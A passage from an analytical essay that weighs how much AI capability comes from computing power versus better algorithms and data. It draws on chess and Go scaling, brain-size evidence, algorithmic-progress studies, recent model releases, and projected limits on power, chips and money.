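Thompson and colleagues give two reasons for their causal interpretation. Engineers in these fields run experiments, such as letting a weather model compute for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. The computers' owners also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and would have been unlikely to do so without seeing results. Both reasons are good evidence that computing power helps, but neither shows that it accounts for all 242 points.

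An appendix to their paper applies a stricter test by comparing changes in strength with changes in computing power, rather than their levels. Two series that merely rise together over time should not pass it. The figure for Go fell only modestly, from 246 points to 209. The figure for chess fell to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the variation. The test is harsh because it gives programmers no time to adapt to new hardware, but it leaves the size of the effect in chess very uncertain.

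Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher can change the computing power and leave the method alone. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points on every size of board with the method unchanged, twice the historical figure for chess.

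A Hex network with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, in which each player draws random numbers, the highest number wins, and one player gets twice as many draws. Perhaps a Hex network in effect has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and the network that finds the best one wins. Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

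Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested the strictest reading of "compute alone". He trained a small chess network for two and a half days, then kept it fixed and varied how many searches it ran before each move.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

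Extra search took the same network from roughly the level of an average player to a rating above Carlsen's record. This is the clearest case of a fixed system going from weak to strong on hardware alone. But the gains per tenfold increase shrank each time, so the returns were worse than logarithmic. (The two largest searches explored several lines in parallel, which may have cost them some strength.)

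Braun measured these ratings against a single opponent, the chess program Stockfish, so they are not strictly comparable with human ones. In *CHSM8* (2026), a program called Matilda had a rating of 3,009 based on its games against Stockfish alone, but 2,674 in a fit to games among all the programs tested. That difference is larger than the historical gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

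### Does the ceiling come soon after the human level?

In an online debate in 2023, one participant argued that diminishing returns would keep AI close to the human level, because gains shrink as compute grows and every task has a ceiling. An AI might write code that runs 10% faster than the best human code, but an infinitely intelligent one might manage only 11%. He applied the same reasoning to Go. If the best programs are about nine handicap stones stronger than people, and perfect play would be perhaps eleven stones stronger, then people with enough extra stones could beat any program, however intelligent.

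His opponent replied that Go programs had the same diminishing returns and still passed through the human level fairly quickly. He accepted that tasks have ceilings, but saw no reason why those ceilings should be just above the level of the best human. By the same logic, he argued, someone in the 1920s could have ruled out atomic bombs because explosives had also been giving diminishing returns.

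The evidence from games favours the reply about ceilings. Hex does have a ceiling, and the best of Jones's networks reached it. But harder versions of the game left more room for improvement, since each extra row and column on the board widened the gap between random and perfect play by another 500 points and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Nobody has found the ceiling in chess. On one rating list the best program rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a different list that had Stockfish at 3,652 in April 2026. The point about handicap stones is reasonable, but it concerns whether people could still win with more resources, not whether the program becomes a stronger player.

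The claim that Go programs crossed the human range quickly is weaker. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that they took over 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017, compared with about 49 years for chess. Progress seems fast because of the final stretch, from the first even-handed win over a professional in 2015 to the defeat of the world's top-ranked player in 2017. Developers had a new method and a much larger hardware budget by then, so we can learn little from those two years about the returns to computing power alone.

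Even with the same returns to computing power, the time it takes to go from weak to strong also depends on how fast computing power grows. At the chess rate of 242 rating points per tenfold increase, going from a beginner's rating to Carlsen's would take about 60 years if computing power grew 38% a year, as it did in chess. If it doubled every year or so, as in Go, it would take about 30 years. With the fourfold annual growth that Ord cites for AI training, it would take 14 years, and going from an average player to a professional would take about five. Nobody knows whether general ability improves with computing power at anything like the rate in chess.

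### How wide is the human range?

Both sides of that debate made assumptions about how far apart poor and brilliant human performers are. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed this gap in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He began with Yudkowsky's view that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. If so, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from average human intelligence to Einstein's in a day. Alexander had found this convincing until he saw Grace's data, which showed machines taking decades to cross the human range in one field after another.

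He considered several ways to reconcile the two. Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations keep human ability varied. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that does not mean the machine is easy to improve, so we may learn little from the spread in human ability about how hard it is to build something better.

Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagined a girl with a powerful gaming computer. Her parents have locked it so that it only runs Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which is very slow even though the computer is fast. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and the best players may simply have found a better way to use the brains they have. If so, the human range should be narrower in tasks that brains evolved to do. Image recognition offers some support for this, since AI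 Impacts (2020) found that machines took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

Machines may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average stays in the human range for a long time. Alexander agreed that this happens but found it odd that the average should land there so often. The explanation fits the uneven language models of 2026 well. How long such a system took to become strong would depend on its weakest skills, and an overall rating would be a poor measure of them.

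His last suggestion was that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. On an invented scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, an average person might score 100 and Einstein 200. A weak general AI that had just reached the bottom of the human range would then still be a long way from the top.

### What a board game leaves out

A chess program has a perfect simulator, because the rules determine what follows from any move. It also has unlimited practice. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million games against itself, almost all of which ended in an indisputable result. A company cannot launch a product millions of times to see what works. Mathematics and programming come closest to the conditions of a game because they have automatic checkers, so logarithmic returns of this kind seem most likely to carry over there.

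Computing power also had an advantage in chess because programmers already had a procedure that worked in principle. A program that examined every line of play to the end would play perfectly, and even the simple methods of the 1950s could do this with enough time. Faster hardware brought programs closer to perfect play. Nobody has shown that a weak general system is running a procedure like that.

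Language models show how much the method matters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters plays chess at grandmaster level without any search. As of April 2026, the paper's researchers knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words, although language models are usually far larger than that network.

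Logarithmic returns also occur in weather forecasting, but they led to a more modest result there than in games. The US weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. That improvement is very useful to farmers and airlines, but it is far smaller than game programs' progress from beginner to unbeatable.

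### What larger brains bought

Animal brains are the only case in which general intelligence has already appeared, so they are an obvious place to check how much size helps. The human brain is around four times as large as a chimpanzee's. In chess, quadrupling the computing power adds about 146 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 70% against the original program. The gap between what humans and chimpanzees achieve is surely much larger, so either brain size helps far more than computing power did in chess, or something else caused most of the gap.

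The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected of a primate brain of its size. People who believe in scale often cite this finding because it counts against the idea that the human brain is built from special material. But it doesn't show how much ability each additional neuron adds, only how many neurons fit into a brain.

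Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to use evolutionary history to estimate the returns on greater brainpower. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work for 19%, and extra thinking brought almost no further benefit, natural selection should have favored a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient, so the benefits of larger brains must have continued to outweigh the extra energy they used. He also observed that the whole transition to human brains took a fourfold increase in size, not a hundredfold one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every modest gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

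This argument supports hardware alone less than it seems to. Yudkowsky himself thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. On his account, better algorithms and extra brain tissue each made the other more valuable. Adding hardware to an unchanged AI leaves out the improvement in algorithms.

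Differences among living people provide only weak evidence. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, so size accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. Some of that may be due to good nutrition or a healthy childhood, which could increase both brain size and IQ. Slate Star Codex cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The largest brain was over 40% larger than the smallest, but a difference of that size does not make a person superintelligent.

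On a rival account, human success is due mostly to culture and language. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were much better at learning from others and understanding others' intentions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success depends mainly on knowledge that built up over many generations and that no individual could have worked out alone. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold once they could learn reliably from one another, and much of their later progress came from the knowledge they passed on rather than from larger brains.

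The children in that experiment were very young, so it cannot show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well. Learning from others may itself require a large brain. But if humans are more capable than chimpanzees mostly because of culture, the comparison is a poor guide to what more hardware would do for an AI. A language model has already trained on a large part of what people have written down, so it starts with much of the knowledge that our ancestors took so long to accumulate.

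## Separating what hardware contributed from what algorithms contributed

Brains, language and culture changed together in human evolution, so nobody can say how much of our success came from brain size. The causes of AI progress are hard to separate for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, but researchers also changed their methods and data over the same years. Forecasters will expect too much from hardware alone if they credit it with all the progress, and too little if they credit only new ideas.

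### Two ways to divide the credit

One way to separate the two contributions is to fit a single formula to the compute, release date and performance of many past models. If later models do better with the same compute, researchers attribute the improvement to their algorithms. The other way is to test old algorithms on new hardware and new algorithms on old hardware.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the statistical route. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let a model's parameters and training text count for more the later it appeared. In simplified form,

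effective compute = actual compute × 2^(t/T)

where t is the time since some starting date and T is how long better methods take to halve the compute needed for a given loss. Their fit to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 gave a T of roughly eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. At eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

From 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by about 22,000. Developers increased actual compute about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for 58% of the total growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would have contributed a factor of only about 23 to that millionfold increase, so larger budgets must have supplied most of the rest.

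Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor had reduced the models' prediction error. The answer depends on the order in which the factors arrive. Suppose more compute and better algorithms would each halve the reducible loss. Whichever comes first removes half of it, and the other removes only a quarter. A standard solution, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and so gives each the same credit. By this measure, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share due to algorithms seems to have fallen over time. It was 41% between a network from 2012 and one from 2016, but only 7% between GPT-3 and an early transformer from 2018. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.)

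This split is uncertain even as a description of the past, because compute and methods improved together and a fit can't cleanly separate them. The chess regression has the same weakness. The formula also assumes that everyone had equally good methods at any given date, but the labs with the most hardware probably had the best methods too. The 230 models include no direct example of a gain as large as 10,000, let alone 22,000.

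### Rerunning history

Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte's team ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

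In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown isolated the contribution of algorithms to progress in image recognition. They rebuilt later networks and found that by 2019, matching the best network of 2012 took 44 times less compute. They also summarise an older survey by Grace of chess, Go and three other fields. In many of these, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. Grace advised treating those figures as optimistic, partly because people tend to study problems where progress is fast.

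By rough estimates, modern chess software on an ordinary 1990s processor would play at about the strength of that era's world champion. IBM built Deep Blue specially to beat Kasparov, but ordinary computers of the time were already fast enough to do it with a better program. In the opposite test, which ran an old program on new hardware, computing power also accounted for at most half of the improvement.

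The estimate for the 1990s processor slightly understates hardware's contribution. Programmers improved modern chess software by having it play enormous numbers of test games, which would have been impractical on 1990s machines. Language models may have a similar history. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. So some of the improvement that a rerun attributes to software should be credited to the hardware used to develop that software.

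### Why the newer estimates disagree

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, repeated the statistical exercise with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They began by measuring what compute does when the method stays the same. Each generation of Meta's Llama models has several sizes that share a training recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute. The formula is

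capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit from compute and b is the quality of the method. Three generations of Llama gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

But k varied a lot between the generations. Llama 2 gave 0.20, which implies a yearly factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies 20. A lower k means that compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. The full range of yearly factors runs from 1, meaning no progress in methods, to 50. The leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and better methods supplied somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 of those points, so algorithms could account for anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of recent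 progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher rate of algorithmic progress, 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It covers post-training as well as the main training run, and it tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This measures how fast developers catch up to a level others have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers, and the estimate excludes the compute that went into the stronger model. *DistilBERT*, an early example of training on another model's answers, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute.

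Estimates of algorithmic progress are unstable because the data are thin. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to an absurd 244 million-fold gain a year. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The article's own estimate is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but it warns that this guess might change from day to day.

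### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formulas above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern improvements from small networks of up to 29 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the networks then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change from the older network design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Both figures are far below 22,000.

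Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. The larger one is the move to transformers from the LSTM, a design common before 2017 that reads text one token at a time. Hestness and colleagues had found no difference in slope between designs, but here the transformer's curve was clearly steeper. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a gain of 352 times from this change. The other change is the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's, which gives a gain of 3.7 times at that scale. Everything else multiplies the gain by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,400 times.

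On this estimate, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, would only match a modern transformer trained with about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Better hardware alone, applied to the methods of 2012, would have produced very little of the progress made since then.

It also means that past progress can't be divided cleanly between hardware and algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 20% under an old method and by 30% under a new one, and that both methods start at the same loss.

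| | Old hardware | A million times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| New method | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The new method gives no benefit on the old hardware, but on the new hardware the old method would need about 3,900 times as much compute to match it. Anyone who measured this gap every year as hardware improved would report rapid algorithmic progress throughout, even if nobody had changed either method since the beginning. The last improvement, from 0.26 to 0.12, requires both the new method and the new hardware, so any rule for dividing the credit between them is arbitrary.

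The choice of comparison matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as high.

How much a weak general system would gain from more hardware therefore depends on how steeply its method improves with scale. If the improvement is steep, more hardware will bring gains that older studies would have recorded as algorithmic progress, and compute alone can do more than the 58% suggests. If the method is more like an LSTM, the system's owner could spend a fortune on hardware for very little improvement. Small experiments may not show which case applies, because a method that scales well can look ordinary at small scale.

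The evidence for this comes from one set of small experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change them a lot. Better tuning might also have made the LSTMs scale better. I trust the figure of 352 much less than the finding that some gains grow with scale.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

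Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may have come from better training text, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while the later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure old forum posts, but no benchmark measures that.

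For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of old and new recipes and text. On a set of fairly easy tests, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and text together cut it by a factor of only about 15, well short of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

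They warn against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered. Many improvements in network design allow developers to use more compute by keeping large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Careful filtering of training text probably helps small models most, since they have little room for useless facts, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which was too little to test either effect.

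| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models on many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | reruns of methods, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | small reruns of methods and text, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |

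These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The catch-up figure is the least useful one here, since nobody can copy a strong general system before somebody has built one. Better training text is also hard to credit to either hardware or human work. People choose and filter it, but developers increasingly generate it with large models, which takes a lot of hardware that the estimates leave out.

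### Recent models as natural experiments

A company sometimes releases a big model and a smarter one within a few months, which gives outsiders about as close to an experiment as they can get. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and GPT-5 used less pre-training compute (the computing used for the main training run on text). The compute comparison relies on Epoch AI's estimates because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size or training compute.

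On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. With their average value of k, a gain of that size from compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, also outscored GPT-4.5, at 2.16, which counts against the view that only size matters. But GPT-5's score comes from a setting that allows long reasoning, so some of its gain over GPT-4.5 came from extra inference compute, which is also a hardware contribution.

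The episode also doesn't show that larger training runs had stopped improving models. To match the growth between earlier GPT generations, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of that size would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for users and experiments. Training models to reason improved them with much less compute. OpenAI's choice is good evidence that this was the more efficient use of its chips in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what the larger run would have produced.

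xAI went the other way with Grok 4, reportedly pre-training it on more data than any earlier model, and got something roughly level with its rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought the company had tried to force its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said.

In 2026 the evidence seemed to shift back toward large-scale pre-training. Many commentators took Anthropic's Claude Mythos as proof that it still worked. They may be right, but they relied on outside guesses about the model's size. Khatri and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning gets further when it starts from a larger model, so even if a jump in size were confirmed, the improvement would be due to both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

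*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, jointly credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." It doesn't give the model's size or training compute. Astra is therefore strong evidence that progress continued, but it tells us almost nothing about why. As models have improved, companies have published less of the information forecasters need to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms.

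### One model, two scores

Astra does provide one clean comparison, but it is between two harnesses, not between amounts of training compute or training methods. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and passes information to and from it. The test was ARC-AGI-3, which measures whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9%, achieved with a harness that uses its own features for managing what information the model keeps available during a long task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.

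The 37-point gap is larger than the difference between Astra's score on the standard harness and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Changes to ordinary software raised the score more than replacing one leading model with another. OpenAI says the changes were to two settings and did not specifically target this test.

A system can therefore look weak because of its harness, the program around the model. An owner who then bought hardware for a bigger training run would be solving the wrong problem. But we don't know whether the better harness used more inference compute, and a single test with long interactive tasks may exaggerate how much a harness usually matters.

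### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods able to use more and more computation had always won in the long run. Methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject did well for a while and then fell behind, which is a bitter lesson for researchers because they like to build in what they know. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

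Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues for search and learning because they are general methods that improve with more computation. People often cite it for the broader claim that hardware is enough, but somebody had to invent versions of search and learning that worked. The LSTM and the transformer are both general learning methods in Sutton's sense, yet the transformer apparently made hundreds of times better use of the hardware. The essay gives good advice about which ideas to look for, but it doesn't show that researchers can stop looking for better ones.

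In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But his list of remaining work included making models more compute efficient, which is work on algorithms.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed. His main evidence was Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made basic mistakes in mathematics and spelling. He expected that letting models think longer would help mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate as many checked examples as they need, and he thought reliable AI would probably require new ideas.

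Marcus was right that companies could not build a strong general AI just by enlarging the main training run, and they largely stopped trying in 2025. His doubts about what would replace it have proved less accurate. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which fits his point about mathematics. But it also reports that Astra raised the score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, from 18.1% to 41.4%, which is still far from reliable. Marcus could also argue that training models to reason was itself a new idea. The progress of 2026 would then support him, though it came from the companies he had accused of making only mild improvements.

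Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading believer in scale, moved towards the critics in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. Models have improved quickly since then, although no company has announced a new principle of the kind he was hoping for. This is some evidence against his view, but the companies keep their methods secret, and OpenAI credits "years of research" for Astra.

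LeCun argues that the text that language models learn from describes the physical world poorly, and that a system needs to learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, before it can plan well. His remark about teenagers learning to drive rests on this argument. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence against his view, since Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But those levels are small simulated worlds, so LeCun could still be right about driving.

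Sutton now doubts that language models are an example of his lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate what people have written, which makes them one more method built on human knowledge, and that systems that can learn from their own experience will eventually overtake them. Reinforcement learning has since brought the models somewhat closer to learning from experience, but the training stops when the company releases the model. For long tasks, OpenAI now has Astra keep notes that it can search later, but this is not learning from experience in Sutton's sense because the model's parameters stay the same.

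## Counting how much more compute and data can be had

Using ten times the training compute cuts a language model's reducible loss by about 30%, so a forecaster also needs to know how many more tenfold increases are possible. Compute has so far grown fast enough to make up for these poor returns. This can continue only while companies can find enough electricity, chips, money and training text.

### How fast training compute grows

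Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months.

The compute in a training run is the performance of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the run. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter account of an Epoch AI study, puts annual growth in leading machines at 1.6-fold for the number of chips and 2.5-fold for total performance, so performance per chip must also have grown about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) puts growth in the length of runs at about 20% a year since 2010. Together, these rates multiply to about threefold a year, well short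 of fivefold. The rates come from different samples, and companies may also have given their largest runs a growing share of their chips.

Money pays for the chips, so it is not a separate factor, but growth in spending matters because budgets can stop growing. According to Epoch AI, the cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine. Cost therefore grew 1.9-fold a year and performance 2.5-fold, so a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing power as it had a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in performance came from spending more.

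| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Chips in a leading machine | 1.6 times |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times |
| Length of a run | 1.2 times |
| Cost of a leading machine | 1.9 times |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |

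The last two rows are the most recent, and both are below five. Training runs cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips forever.

### What Epoch AI expected for 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each limit, taken separately, would allow. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

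| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

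In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would likely run short first. Its September 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still expected the trends to continue and named a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Newer figures have changed parts of the 2024 estimate.

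### Power

To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a 27-megawatt cluster. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts with the same chips in the same time. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

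A later Epoch AI projection was higher. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that, if the trends of early 2025 continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, the largest data centre when it compiled the figure, at about 1.1 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of supply now looks generous about how much power one training run could get. Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, that the largest company would get a third of this, and that 80% of the company's share, or 8 gigawatts, could go to one run. But it later reported that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If training gets a third of the company's share instead of 80%, the run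 has 3.3 gigawatts, enough for only about 10²⁹ FLOP. A company could still pause other work to finish an important run.

The grid is a bigger obstacle to powering a training run than building power plants. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a run to cost about 40% as much as its chips by 2030. But as of 2024, new transmission lines took about ten years, and new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Developers can avoid some of this delay by spreading a run over several sites, since the sites need to combine their results only once per batch of training text.

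### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the January total at just over 15 million.

But that total is rising quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI does not consider the signs of a further slowdown statistically significant. If the world's total also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million H100-equivalents early in 2028. A company with a fifth of that total would then have its 20 million.

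Computing power grows through both more chips and better chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. In 2024 the main obstacles to faster production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, planned to raise packaging capacity by 60% a year. With Epoch AI's estimate of 44% more performance per chip each year, computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year, close to the growth that followed.

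AI companies can also take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would multiply their compute by five at most, and they could do this only once.

Putting so many chips in one place takes longer. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If each H100-equivalent there does as much work per day as each chip that trained Llama 3.1, 100 days of training would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 26 times Grok 4's total. This is probably the most reliable near-term figure because it depends on a construction plan rather than a trend line, although construction can be delayed.

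### Money

The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, 20 million of them would cost a trillion dollars. If the price of computing power halves every two years, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, they would cost about $250 billion in 2030.

Even the richest companies could not easily pay that from income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings. The growth would not stop at once, but spending cannot double every 13 months for long if income grows more slowly.

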